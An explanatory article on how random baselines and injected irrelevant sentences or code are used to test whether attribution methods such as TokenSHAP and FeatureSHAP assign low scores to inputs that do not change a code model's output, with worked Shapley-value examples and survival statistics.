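# Random baselines in tests of whether attribution methods identify irrelevant inputs in code generation and summarisation

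## What attribution methods claim, and why irrelevant inputs can test them

An attribution method scores each part of a machine-learning model's input for its influence on the model's output. For an image classifier, the parts may be pixels. For a large language model, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, they may be tokens, sentences or lines of code. Developers use the scores to debug a model, rewrite a prompt, or judge how far to rely on an answer. Wrong scores mislead them in each of these tasks, and the scores are hard to check because there is seldom an independent record of what influenced an output.

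One check adds text to the input that does not change the output. A sound method should give that text little or no credit. For comparison, researchers also run a random baseline, which gives every part of the input a random score. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2026; preprint December 2025), by Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, is the main example for program code. It studies the attribution method FeatureSHAP, using a check adapted from TokenSHAP, a 2024 method that scores single tokens.

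### One prompt and its scores

Consider a prompt of three sentences for a model that writes code:

1. Write a function that sorts a list of numbers.
2. Put the largest number first.
3. Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves using sonar echoes that humans cannot perceive.

The third sentence is Vitale and colleagues' example of text to insert into a prompt for a sorting function. Each sentence here is a feature, the unit that receives a score. Suppose a model returns the same function, character for character, with and without the zebra sentence, and an attribution method scores the three sentences 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

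Nobody can look up whether scores of 0.7 and 0.3 are right. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reviewed the tests then in use for image models and found each of them ambiguous. One test is to alter the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the model's confidence drops, but it may drop only because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data. Another is to draw a box around the object in the picture and measure how much of the attribution falls inside it, but the surroundings may contribute too, as a leaf may help a network to recognise a butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that separated a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from side effects of altering the data.

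This difficulty persists with language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that replacing tokens with zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks gives a model inputs unlike those it was trained on, so the change in output partly reflects unreliable predictions on unfamiliar text. They propose training models on masked inputs from the start. They have an interest in this argument because they are promoting such a model, but their objection matches the one from 2017.

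Even a low score is hard to interpret when the prompt is real. Vitale and colleagues discuss a prompt whose final requirement receives almost no attribution. The model may have failed to act on the requirement, in which case the code may be wrong, or it may have produced code that meets the requirement anyway. We can't tell from either explanation whether the score is accurate. Because Vitale and colleagues have no correct scores for the original parts of a prompt, they confine the measurement to text they have added themselves. If an added sentence has no influence on the output, they know in advance that its score should be zero.

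### The Shapley value and the null player

FeatureSHAP and TokenSHAP both estimate Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing attribution methods share one additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values meet a short list of requirements.

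In the version for language models, the features are the players. A coalition is a subset of the features that stays in the input while the rest are absent. The payoff is a number computed from the model's output, often the similarity between the output for the coalition and the output for the full input. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, apply the standard formula to parts of a prompt:

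$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq X\setminus\{x_i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{x_i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

- $X$ is the set of all features, and $n$ is their number.
- $x_i$ is the feature under examination, and $\phi_i(v)$ is its Shapley value.
- $S$ stands in turn for every coalition that lacks $x_i$, the empty one included; $|S|$ is the number of features in it.
- $v(S)$ is the payoff of the coalition $S$, and $v(S\cup\{x_i\})$ is the payoff once $x_i$ joins it.
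- The fraction is a weight. The exclamation mark denotes a factorial ($3! = 3\times2\times1$), and the weight equals the share of all possible orders of adding the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $x_i$.

The Shapley value is thus the change in payoff when the feature joins, averaged over all orders of joining. Invented payoffs for the sorting prompt illustrate the arithmetic. The two cases differ in a single row.

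| Sentences kept | Payoff, case A | Payoff, case B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

In case A, the first sentence raises the payoff by 0.6 when it joins the empty coalition (weight 1/3), by 0.8 when it joins sentence 2 (weight 1/6), by 0.6 when it joins sentence 3 (weight 1/6) and by 0.8 when it joins both (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is 0.7. The same calculation gives the second sentence 0.3. The zebra sentence does not change the payoff of any of the four coalitions it can join, so its score is zero. The three scores add up to 1, the difference between the payoff of the full prompt and that of the empty one. Game theorists call this property efficiency.

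A null player adds nothing to any coalition, and the null-player property, or dummy property, requires that such a player receive zero. It is one of the axioms that together determine the Shapley value. Methods that do not compute Shapley values can satisfy it too. Sundararajan and colleagues require that an input variable on which the network's function does not depend always receive zero attribution, and their method, integrated gradients, meets this requirement. The "missingness" property in Lundberg and Lee sounds similar but concerns features that are absent from the original input.

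The condition "in any coalition" is strong, and case B shows how a feature can fail it unnoticed. The full prompt produces the same function with or without the zebra sentence. But when sentence 1 is missing, the zebra sentence affects what the model writes, and the payoff happens to rise from 0.2 to 0.5. One of the four differences is therefore 0.3, with a weight of 1/6, which gives the zebra sentence a Shapley value of 0.05. This value is correct, even though deleting the sentence from the full prompt changes nothing.

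Redundancy has the same effect, but more strongly. If the zebra sentence were replaced with "Sort in descending order", deleting the new sentence might well leave the output unchanged, because sentence 2 already contains that instruction. In a coalition without sentence 2, however, the new sentence would matter a good deal.

Leave-one-out scoring avoids the complication by removing one feature at a time, keeping all the others, and taking the difference in payoff as the score. If removing a feature leaves the output unchanged, its score is exactly zero. However, leave-one-out scores need not add up to the total payoff. Naudot and colleagues give the case of two features that produce a payoff of 1 together and nothing separately. Removing either one loses the whole payoff, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to 2.

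The two kinds of score can differ widely in practice. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* warns against interpreting a Shapley value as the change that results from removing a feature. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, computed both quantities for a prompt that asks a language model to choose between two flights. Removing a single price or travel time from the full prompt changed the answer by several times that item's Shapley value, because the Shapley value also averages over fragments of the prompt in which a lone price means little.

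If removing a feature from the full input leaves the output unchanged, the correct attribution under a method based on Shapley values may still not be zero. With ten features, the feature could change the output in any of 512 pairs of inputs that differ only in whether they include it, and removing it from the full input tests only one of those pairs.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

Papers on attribution use the word "baseline" for two unrelated things. In integrated gradients and similar methods, it means a neutral input against which the method measures influence. Sundararajan and colleagues reason that people who blame a cause for an event implicitly imagine the event without the cause, and that a method needs an input to represent that absence. They suggest a black image for vision models and a vector of zeros for text models. Naudot and colleagues use an empty string, and Mohammadi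 uses a prompt in which an underscore replaces every word. "Reference input" is a clearer name for all of these. The methods assume that this input is neutral, but Mohammadi points out that a model can respond strongly to a line of underscores.

A random baseline is a comparison method that assigns scores by chance, without using a reference input or running the model. Any real attribution method should perform better.

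### The two tasks

Vitale and colleagues test attribution methods on code generation and code summarisation. In code generation, the model receives a description of what a function should do and writes the function. The prompts come from BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python programming tasks. In code summarisation, the model receives a function and writes a short description of it. The inputs are 846 Python functions from a cleaned version of the CodeSearchNet dataset. The generated code need not work and the summary need not be accurate for the test, because the attribution scores are meant to explain whatever the model wrote.

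The models ran with greedy decoding, in which the model emits the token with the highest probability at each step. The usual alternative, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities, would undermine the test. Naudot and colleagues point out that the same coalition can then produce two different outputs. A sentence with no influence would sometimes appear to change the output, and an attribution method would register the difference. Greedy decoding removes this source of variation, at least in principle.

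A method needs a comparator to turn outputs into payoffs. The comparator measures how similar the original output is to the output after features are removed. FeatureSHAP uses a different comparator for each task, and for code it uses CodeBLEU. *CodeBLEU* (2020) defines this measure as a weighted sum of four parts: the overlap of short token sequences, the same overlap with different weights for different tokens, a comparison of syntax trees, and a comparison of data flow. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) explains that the syntax part counts how many subtrees of one program's parse tree also appear in the other's, and that the data-flow part checks whether variables take their values from the same places.

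Summaries are compared using BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), which compares the tokens of two texts through contextual embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each token's meaning in its surroundings. A paraphrase can therefore score well without repeating the same words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues developed the measure on machine translations and image captions.

Vitale and colleagues chose both comparators because they give graded scores. A pass-or-fail test would not distinguish between two functions that both fail, and an exact-match test would count two equivalent functions as entirely different if their text differed at all.

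### Irrelevant to the task, or without influence on the output

Any reader can tell that the sentence about zebras is irrelevant to sorting. But this is a judgement about the task, not the model, so it doesn't establish whether the sentence influenced the function that a particular model wrote.

The flight prompt in Mohammadi shows how far the inputs that people consider relevant can differ from those that influence a model. Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, Flight B costs $350 and takes two, and the model must answer with one letter. In a revised version of the paper that covers recent open-weight models, Mohammadi inserted four zero-width spaces, which readers cannot see, after the question. The probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531, making it the more likely answer. When Mohammadi divided the credit for Muse Glimmer's answer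 to the unaltered prompt among the pieces of that prompt, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2%. The most influential piece was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer A or B. An evaluator who took human relevance as the standard would mark these scores as errors, even though they may describe the model quite accurately.

Conversely, a requirement can be central to the task but have no influence if the model would have written the same code without it.

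An input is irrelevant in these tests if it does not influence the model's output. Nonsense is a convenient candidate because adding it often leaves the output unchanged, but each piece counts as irrelevant only after someone has run the model and confirmed this. The result applies only to the model tested, since a sentence that does not change one model's code may change another's.

Whether an input has influence also depends on what counts as the output. In a second experiment, Mohammadi inserted five blank lines after the flight question, and the probability that Google's Gemma 4 12B assigned to the cheaper flight fell from 0.915 to 0.593. The cheaper flight remained the likelier answer, so greedy decoding between the two letters would return the same one as before. The blank lines therefore had a large effect on the probabilities but none on the text of the answer, which is the output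 the FeatureSHAP study uses.

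## How TokenSHAP and FeatureSHAP compute their scores

TokenSHAP and FeatureSHAP both delete parts of an input, rerun the model on the rest, and measure how much the new output differs from the original. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on commercial models whose weights are secret. The main difference is that TokenSHAP deletes tokens, while FeatureSHAP deletes larger features such as clauses or program statements.

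### TokenSHAP step by step

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, describe the following procedure for a prompt of $n$ tokens:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and keep the output.
2. Make $n$ shortened prompts, each lacking one token. Add a random sample of other coalitions if the budget allows.
3. Run the model on every shortened prompt.
4. Measure how similar each new output is to the original one.
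5. For each token, take the mean similarity of the coalitions that contain it and subtract the mean similarity of those that lack it.
6. Normalise the results so that users can compare scores across prompts and models.

Step 4 uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which turns a text into a list of word weights. A word's weight rises with the number of times it occurs in the text and falls with the number of texts that contain it. The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 if the weights have the same proportions and 0 if the texts share no words. Word order has no effect, so `a - b` and `b - a` count as identical, which is a drawback for code.

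Step 5 gives each token a raw score:

$$r_i=\operatorname{mean}\{v(S): x_i\in S\}-\operatorname{mean}\{v(S): x_i\notin S\}$$

Here $v(S)$ is the similarity between the output for coalition $S$ and the original output, and each mean covers only the coalitions the method has run. A token gets a high raw score if the outputs are closer to the original when it is present than when it is absent.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt call this an estimate of the Shapley value, but the two quantities differ even when the method runs every coalition. The Shapley formula weights coalitions by size, whereas a plain mean, known in game theory as the Banzhaf value, weights them equally. In case B of the sorting prompt, where the zebra sentence changes the payoff of one coalition by 0.3, the sentence's Shapley value is 0.05 and its Banzhaf value is 0.075. Sampling more coalitions evenly would bring the estimate closer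 to 0.075.

### The three parts of FeatureSHAP

Vitale and colleagues built FeatureSHAP on TokenSHAP and divided it into three parts that a developer can replace. The splitter cuts the input into features, the modifier alters some of them, and the comparator measures the effect on the output. The features must cover the whole input without overlapping, and the splitter must not change the wording.

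For code generation, the splitter is a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Its instructions contain three worked examples and require it to return a numbered list of exact extracts from the prompt. The program then checks that the joined extracts reproduce the original text. One worked example divides a description of a file-searching function into nine features. Some cuts fall mid-sentence, and two features, "Note that:" and "The function should output with:", contain no requirement.

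For code summarisation, the splitter uses Tree-sitter, a parser that turns source code into a syntax tree. It makes one feature of the function's declaration and one of each top-level statement. Each feature runs from the start of its statement to the start of the next. This short function has four features:

```python
def average(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        total += x
    return total / len(xs)
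```

The loop and its body form a single feature because the line inside the loop is not a top-level statement.

The parser always divides a given function the same way, but the prompt splitter uses a language model, which may divide the same prompt differently each time. Vitale and colleagues therefore ran the splitter ten times on each BigCodeBench prompt and recorded the share of runs that produced the most common division. This stability ratio averaged about 0.86. The median was 1.0, so at least half of the prompts produced the same division every time. For the least stable prompts the ratio was 0.2, so no division appeared more than twice in ten runs. The attribution for such a prompt depends on which division the splitter returns, because different divisions create different features to score.

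Vitale and colleagues also compared the splitter's divisions with those one of them made by hand for 400 randomly chosen prompts. They used Pk, which measures how often two divisions disagree about whether a pair of positions a fixed distance apart in the text belongs to the same segment. Zero means full agreement. The splitter's mean Pk was 0.121, against 0.259 for a simple rule that splits at full stops and similar punctuation. WindowDiff, a related measure that also penalises a wrong number of boundaries, was 0.128 for the splitter and 0.281 for the rule.

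The splitter's divisions are clearly closer to the annotator's than the punctuation rule's are. But there was only one annotator, who was also an author of the study, so the figures do not show how much two annotators would disagree. The punctuation rule is also a weak comparison if the annotator split sentences internally, as the worked example does.

### Deletion and its side effects

Vitale and colleagues chose to have the modifier delete features instead of replacing them with other text, because the Shapley framework defines importance by whether a feature is present or absent. They acknowledge that deletion can produce inputs unlike the model's training data, and regard this as inherent in methods of this kind.

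The problem differs between prompts and code. Without its first sentence, the sorting prompt still includes the instruction to put the largest number first but never mentions a function. The new output then depends on how the model fills in the missing task, as well as on the loss of the sentence. In the averaging function, deleting `total = 0` leaves code that parses but fails on a non-empty list, because the loop adds to a variable that has no value. Deleting the function declaration leaves a `return` statement outside any function, which is a syntax error in Python.

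The model only has to describe this code, so nobody runs it during attribution. But the model may describe broken code differently from working code, for example by mentioning the missing variable. The comparator would count that remark as a change in the summary, and the deleted statement would get credit for it. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection about altered images. It also applies to TokenSHAP, because deleting "sorts" from "Write a function that sorts a list of numbers" leaves an ungrammatical sentence.

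The comparator must return 1 for identical outputs and 0 for completely different ones. FeatureSHAP replaces TF-IDF with CodeBLEU for generated code and BERTScore for summaries. Both take longer to compute than a comparison of word counts.

### The sampling ratio

A prompt with $n$ features has $2^n-1$ non-empty coalitions, and the sampling ratio sets the share of them that the method runs. Vitale and colleagues set it to 0, which they describe as using "only the essential feature combinations".

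These are the leave-one-out coalitions, which Horovicz and Goldshmidt call essential combinations because each is missing a single token. In the preprint of their paper, they state that a ratio of 0 uses only these combinations. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies the same scheme to the external tools available to an AI agent, such as a calculator or a web search. It first removes each tool in turn and then adds about $\rho(2^n-n-1)$ random coalitions, where $\rho$ is the sampling ratio and $n$ is the number of tools. With eight tools, it needs about 130 runs at a ratio of 0.5 and would need eight at a ratio of 0.

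The published descriptions contain two inconsistencies. The pseudocode in *TokenSHAP* limits the number of coalitions to $n$, so code that followed it literally would never add a random coalition at any ratio. This is probably a misprint, because the paper reports results for ratios up to 1. Vitale and colleagues excluded inputs with more than 12 features from the noise tests, saying that exact Shapley values would take too much computation. Exact values for 12 features require all 4,096 coalitions, including the empty one, but at the stated ratio of 0 the method runs only 12. The setting therefore does not explain why the exclusion was necessary. The exclusion removed about 13% of the BigCodeBench samples and 6% of the CodeSearchNet samples.

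Deleting larger units takes fewer model runs. Vitale and colleagues give the example of a 200-token input that forms only eight features, so leave-one-out scoring would need eight shortened inputs for the features and 200 for the tokens. They measured the time and money each method needed on 400 inputs from each benchmark, using three sizes of the open-weight coding model Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano. FeatureSHAP produced its explanations within a few seconds and needed substantially less of both than TokenSHAP, even with the splitter's work included.

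A ratio above 0 is hardly practical for scoring the tokens of an ordinary prompt. A 200-token prompt has more than $10^{60}$ coalitions, and even a billionth of them would be far too many to run.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared TokenSHAP's scores at different sampling ratios with Shapley values computed from all coalitions. When they always included the leave-one-out coalitions, agreement stayed fairly stable at ratios of 0 and 0.1. A ratio of 0.2 could introduce some noise without much benefit, and accuracy rose above the level of the lowest ratios only from about 0.4. Low ratios make little difference to short prompts because they add few coalitions or none. For example, four tokens have 15 non-empty coalitions. A ratio of 0.2 calls for three of them, so it adds none to the four leave-one-out coalitions already included.

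*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) extends the method to objects in images. It cites *TokenSHAP* for the stronger claim that removing one item at a time achieves 92% correlation with exact Shapley values. However, the TokenSHAP experiment measured cosine similarity, not correlation, and cosine similarity can be high even for uninformative scores. For example, if the true scores of four features were 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, a method that scored every feature 0.25 would have a cosine similarity of 0.74 with them without ranking the features at all.

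Leave-one-out scoring also has an advantage when deletion produces unnatural text, because each altered input lacks only one feature and so stays close to the original. A full Shapley calculation would also run the model on isolated fragments such as "Note that:". But leave-one-out scoring never deletes two features together, so two sentences that repeat the same instruction may both score zero even though the model relied on that instruction.

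### From raw scores to shares of the total

At a sampling ratio of 0, only one coalition lacks a given feature. The second mean in the raw score is therefore a single similarity, $s_i$, the one that remains after the removal of feature $i$. The first mean covers the other $n-1$ similarities. Writing $\bar{s}$ for the average of all $n$ similarities gives

$$r_i=\frac{n}{n-1}\,(\bar{s}-s_i)$$

A feature gets a positive raw score if removing it damages the output more than average, and a negative one if removing it does less damage. The raw scores always add up to zero, so they can't be divided by their sum. But FeatureSHAP returns scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so some other step must come first.

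Horovicz and Goldshmidt do not give the formula for this step, and neither do Vitale and colleagues. A simple rule that meets the requirements is to subtract the smallest raw score from every score and then divide each result by the sum of the results. The table applies this rule to four features, assuming that FeatureSHAP works this way.

| Feature | Similarity after its removal | Mean of the other three | Raw score | Smallest score subtracted | Final score |
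|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.867 | 0.467 | 0.800 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.767 | 0.067 | 0.400 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.700 | -0.200 | 0.133 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.667 | -0.333 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the fourth feature leaves the output unchanged, and its final score is zero. Its raw score of -0.333 is negative only because removing any of the other features changes the output more, not because the feature pushed the model away from its answer.

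An example from the practitioner survey in the preprint by Vitale and colleagues fits the assumed rule. In a function that creates a computing instance, one statement has an attribution of exactly 0.00% and the function's declaration has 45.53%. This does not prove the rule, because setting negative raw scores to zero would also produce exact zeros, giving 0.875, 0.125, 0 and 0 in the four-feature example. Scaling the highest score to 1 and the lowest to 0 would keep every score between 0 and 1, but the total would exceed 1.

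Under the assumed rule, the whole calculation reduces to one expression:

$$a_i=\frac{s_{\max}-s_i}{\sum_j (s_{\max}-s_j)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the final score, $s_{\max}$ is the highest similarity, and the sum runs over all features. The averaging in step 5 cancels out, so FeatureSHAP would return the same scores if it only measured how far the similarity drops when it removes each feature.

The final scores preserve only the relative size of the drops in similarity. Suppose the four similarities were 0.94, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.0. The output would hardly depend on any single feature, but the final scores would again be 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. This is useful when a comparator uses only a narrow part of its range, but a developer who sees 60% on a sentence cannot tell whether deleting it would transform the code or rename a variable.

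The lowest score is also always zero, even if that feature affects the output. With similarities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the final scores are about 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. The fourth feature scores zero even though removing it halves the similarity to the original output. If all the similarities are equal, the expression becomes zero divided by zero, so the program needs a separate rule for that case.

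### Summing token scores

TokenSHAP scores tokens, so its results are not directly comparable with FeatureSHAP's. Vitale and colleagues add up the scores of all the tokens in a feature:

$$A(f)=\sum_{t\in f}\phi_t$$

In this formula, $A(f)$ is the score of feature $f$ and $\phi_t$ is TokenSHAP's score for token $t$. Every token belongs to one feature, so the feature scores still add up to 1. Summing the token scores puts the two methods on the same scale, and Vitale and colleagues consider the comparison fair. However, the summed effects of deleting single words can differ from the effect of deleting the whole sentence.

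The sum of the token scores can be too high for an irrelevant sentence. Deleting the entire zebra sentence may leave the code unchanged, but deleting only "Zebras" leaves a ten-word fragment that may lead the model to change a variable name. TokenSHAP then gives the missing word some credit. If each of the sentence's eleven words were one token with a score of 0.005, the sentence would receive 0.055. Longer features can accumulate more of these small scores.

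The sum can be too low for an important sentence. For example, "Put the largest number first" remains clear without "Put" or without "the", so deleting either word may have no effect. Deleting the whole sentence, however, could reverse the sort order.

The two methods may also compare outputs differently. Vitale and colleagues describe TokenSHAP as using TF-IDF for this comparison. If they kept that measure when they ran it, a gap between the methods' scores could come from the comparison as well as from what each method deletes, so it would not show how much the larger features contribute.

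## How irrelevant inputs are made for code tasks

TokenSHAP's 2024 test added words to prompts without checking whether the words changed the output. FeatureSHAP's test includes that check, and most of the test cases fail it.

### The TokenSHAP test

Horovicz and Goldshmidt took random prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions for language models, and inserted random words at random places. They compared TokenSHAP's scores for the words with random scores and with scores from the language model Llama 3, which was shown a few examples and asked to judge each token's importance.

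| Method | Mean score of original words minus that of inserted words | Same difference for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.017 | -0.017 |
| Llama 3 | 0.019 | -0.001 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.033 | 0.011 |

A good method should give the inserted words lower scores, so a larger difference in means is better. TokenSHAP has the largest, at 0.033. Random scores contain no information about which words were inserted, so their difference should be close to zero, but it is about half of TokenSHAP's. Chance could produce a difference this large in a small sample. Horovicz and Goldshmidt report neither the number of prompts nor a significance test, so it is hard to tell how much of TokenSHAP's difference comes from identifying the inserted words. Llama 3's difference is 0.002 larger than that of random scores, which is too little to interpret.

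The test also assumes that the inserted words are irrelevant. A random word can change a model's answer, especially in a short instruction, where inserting "not" may reverse the meaning. A method would be right to give such a word a high score, but the test would count that score as an error.

### FeatureSHAP's procedure

Vitale and colleagues adapted the test as follows:

1. Divide the prompt or function into features with FeatureSHAP's splitter, and exclude inputs with more than 12 features.
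2. Choose a feature to inject that is about as long as the existing ones.
3. Insert it at a random position among them.
4. Run the model on the original input and on the altered one.
5. Keep the case only if the two outputs are identical, character for character.
6. Run the attribution method on the altered input and record the noise score, which is the injected feature's share of the total attribution.

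Step 5 is the exact-match filter.

For nonsensical injection, the added features come from a pool of 20 seed sentences. Vitale and colleagues asked a GPT model for grammatical but meaningless statements, such as the zebra sentence, then checked by reading that none contained an instruction, a programming task or any other guidance a model might follow. With only 20 sentences, the test covers little variety of nonsense across its 1,140 code-generation prompts. If the program picks sentences evenly, each appears in about 57 of them.

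Cross-sample injection adds a feature from another item of the same benchmark. The program calculates the average length in tokens of the input's own features, then randomly picks a feature from the other items with a length within three tokens of that average. Vitale and colleagues give the example of adding "implement binary search" to a prompt about string manipulation. They consider this setting more realistic and harder, because the added text looks like an ordinary requirement.

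The length limit matters because longer features can receive more credit. However, 20 fixed sentences cannot match the feature lengths of every input. Vitale and colleagues may have shortened or extended the seed sentences to fit, but they do not describe doing so.

Distracting text can also be written for a particular problem. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025) prompts a language model with a template to add irrelevant but realistic constraints to a programming task while keeping it solvable. These constraints suit the task better than a randomly borrowed feature. But they are also instructions, so a model that follows them will change its code, and an exact-match filter would reject the case.

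### Injecting a sentence into a prompt

Vitale and colleagues instruct their splitter using a description of a function that searches JSON files for a string. The description has the format of a BigCodeBench prompt, and the table paraphrases its longer features.

| Feature | Content | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search a directory's JSON files for a string | 18 |
| 2 | Scan the directory for such files | 10 |
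| 3 | Check each file for the string | 17 |
| 4 | "Note that:" | 2 |
| 5 | Match case, and search within the data structure | 17 |
| 6 | Do not just look for a substring | 9 |
| 7 | Return an empty list if nothing matches | 22 |
| 8 | "The function should output with:" | 5 |
| 9 | A list of file paths | 14 |

The average length is 12.7 words. If we treat words as tokens and allow a difference of three either way, the injected feature must have 10 to 15 words. The zebra sentence has 11, so it fits. Only two of the prompt's own features are within that range, so a feature of average length may not be typical of the prompt.

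The sentence can be inserted in ten places, four of which are awkward. Between features 2 and 3, or between 5 and 6, it would interrupt another sentence. After feature 4 or feature 8, it would separate an introductory phrase from the text it introduces. After feature 8, for example, the sentence about zebras would appear where the prompt should describe the function's output. The model may then write different code, and the filter would discard that case. The retained cases therefore probably have the sentence in a harmless position more often than random placement would produce.

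Cross-sample injection also risks borrowing a feature that suits the new prompt. Suppose the program picked the ten-word requirement "Raise a ValueError if the directory path does not exist." This is a sensible addition to a file-searching function, and a capable model would probably follow it. The filter would remove that case too.

### Injecting a feature into source code

Code summarisation raises a further difficulty, because the input is a program. The averaging function used earlier is the kind of short Python function that CodeSearchNet contains. Its four features have 6, 3, 8 and 7 tokens if each name, number and symbol counts as one, so the average is 6 and the injected feature may have between 3 and 9. The zebra sentence is too long. An invented six-word sentence would fit:

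```python
def average(xs):
    total = 0
    Clouds borrow silence from square rivers
    for x in xs:
        total += x
    return total / len(xs)
```

The new line makes the function invalid Python. Starting the line with a hash sign would turn it into a comment and make the function valid again, but Vitale and colleagues do not mention doing this. The choice could affect the results, because a model's summary may mention a broken line but leave out a strange comment.

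With cross-sample injection, the new feature is real Python taken from another function. It can still break the program or change what it does, depending on where it lands. These invented examples all meet the length limit:

| Borrowed feature | Position | Effect on the function |
|---|---|---|
| `count = len(rows)` | before the loop | stops with an error, because `rows` is undefined |
| `total = 1` | before `total = 0` | none |
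| `total = 1` | before the loop | returns a wrong average |
| `return sorted(xs)` | before the loop | returns a sorted list and never reaches the loop |
| `return sorted(xs)` | after the last statement | none |
| `def load(path):` | before the loop | syntax error |

The filter only compares summaries, so it can keep a borrowed statement that completely changes what the program does, as long as the model's summary stays the same. Suppose the model summarises a function as "Returns the average of a list of numbers" and gives the same summary after `return sorted(xs)` is inserted before the loop. The summary is now false, but the filter accepts the inserted statement as irrelevant. This is correct for the test, because the statement didn't influence what the model wrote.

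Irrelevant inputs can be made by adding code that does not change what the program does. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) inserted branches that can never run, functions that nothing calls, and global variables that duplicate local names. They then ran every altered program on the given inputs to confirm that it still worked correctly. This shows that the added code is irrelevant to the program's result, but not that a model will ignore it.

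### How many cases remain

Vitale and colleagues report how many cases passed the filter for each model. The percentages below are shares of the full benchmarks.

| Task | Model | Nonsensical injection | Cross-sample injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation (1,140 prompts) | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 245 (21%) | 114 (10%) |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 395 (35%) | 210 (18%) |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 341 (30%) | 145 (13%) |
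| | GPT-4.1-nano | 127 (11%) | 54 (5%) |
| Code summarisation (846 functions) | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 159 (19%) | 119 (14%) |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 284 (34%) | 186 (22%) |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 203 (24%) | 143 (17%) |
| | GPT-4.1-nano | 217 (26%) | 148 (17%) |

Some of the loss is due to the limit of 12 features, which left roughly 990 prompts and 795 functions. Of these, 13% to 40% of the prompts and 20% to 36% of the functions remained after nonsensical injection. After cross-sample injection, 5% to 21% of the prompts and 15% to 23% of the functions remained.

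Vitale and colleagues chose nonsensical sentences because they should not plausibly influence a model. Yet the generated code was different after a sentence was added for about 60% of the eligible prompts with the 7B model, the most stable of the four, and for about 87% with GPT-4.1-nano. These figures treat every rejected case as a changed output, which assumes that no other step removed inputs.

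A one-character change in the output is enough for rejection, so longer outputs are less likely to pass, other things being equal. If an injection had an independent 1% chance of changing each token, a 20-token summary would stay unchanged 82% of the time and a 150-token function only 22% of the time. Many of the rejections in code generation could therefore come from small changes. But summaries passed nonsensical injection at similar rates to functions, despite usually being much shorter. This may mean that a foreign sentence disrupts a model's output more when it is in source code than when it is in a prompt.

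Cross-sample injection leaves about half as many code-generation cases as nonsensical injection, and about two-thirds to three-quarters as many summarisation cases. The difference is plausible because the model can act on a requirement borrowed from another sample.

Another possible cause of GPT-4.1-nano's low survival rate in code generation is that models run on a provider's servers can return different text for the same prompt. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that greedy decoding only partly removes this variation, so some outputs might have changed without any injection. Running every original prompt twice would show how many, but the published procedure does not include this control.

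### Evidence from other studies

Other researchers have usually measured the effect of irrelevant or misleading content by the accuracy of a model's answers rather than by exact changes in the text. Lam and colleagues asked 17 models to predict the output of short Python programs. Adding garbage code to the programs lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average, adding misleading comments by 13.5, and adding misleading print statements by 13.3.

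One of their models was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Vitale and colleagues also used. On 800 synthetic programs, its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 56.2% with garbage code and to 51.4% with misleading comments. The comments deliberately contradicted the code, so they are more harmful than an irrelevant sentence about zebras. The garbage code is closer to such a sentence because it contains no false claim about what the program does.

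Code summaries appear to depend more on names than on dead code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) took functions from CodeSearchNet and replaced the names of local functions and variables with names from an unrelated function. They compared the summaries with human-written ones using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap from 0 to 100. Four instruction-following models scored between 17.8 and 19.9 on the original code and lost between 4.1 and 6.0 points with the misleading names. Dead code had a less consistent effect, ranging from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 0.3.

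In a related experiment, Shen and colleagues asked models to choose between the correct description of a function and the description of the function that had supplied its misleading names. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 76.1%. This helps explain how a summary could stay the same after a statement that changes the program is inserted, because the model may still treat a function called `average` as one that computes an average. But the effect depends on the task. When the models had to infer a variable's type from code that already determined it, renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points in either direction, and no difference from the original names was statistically significant.

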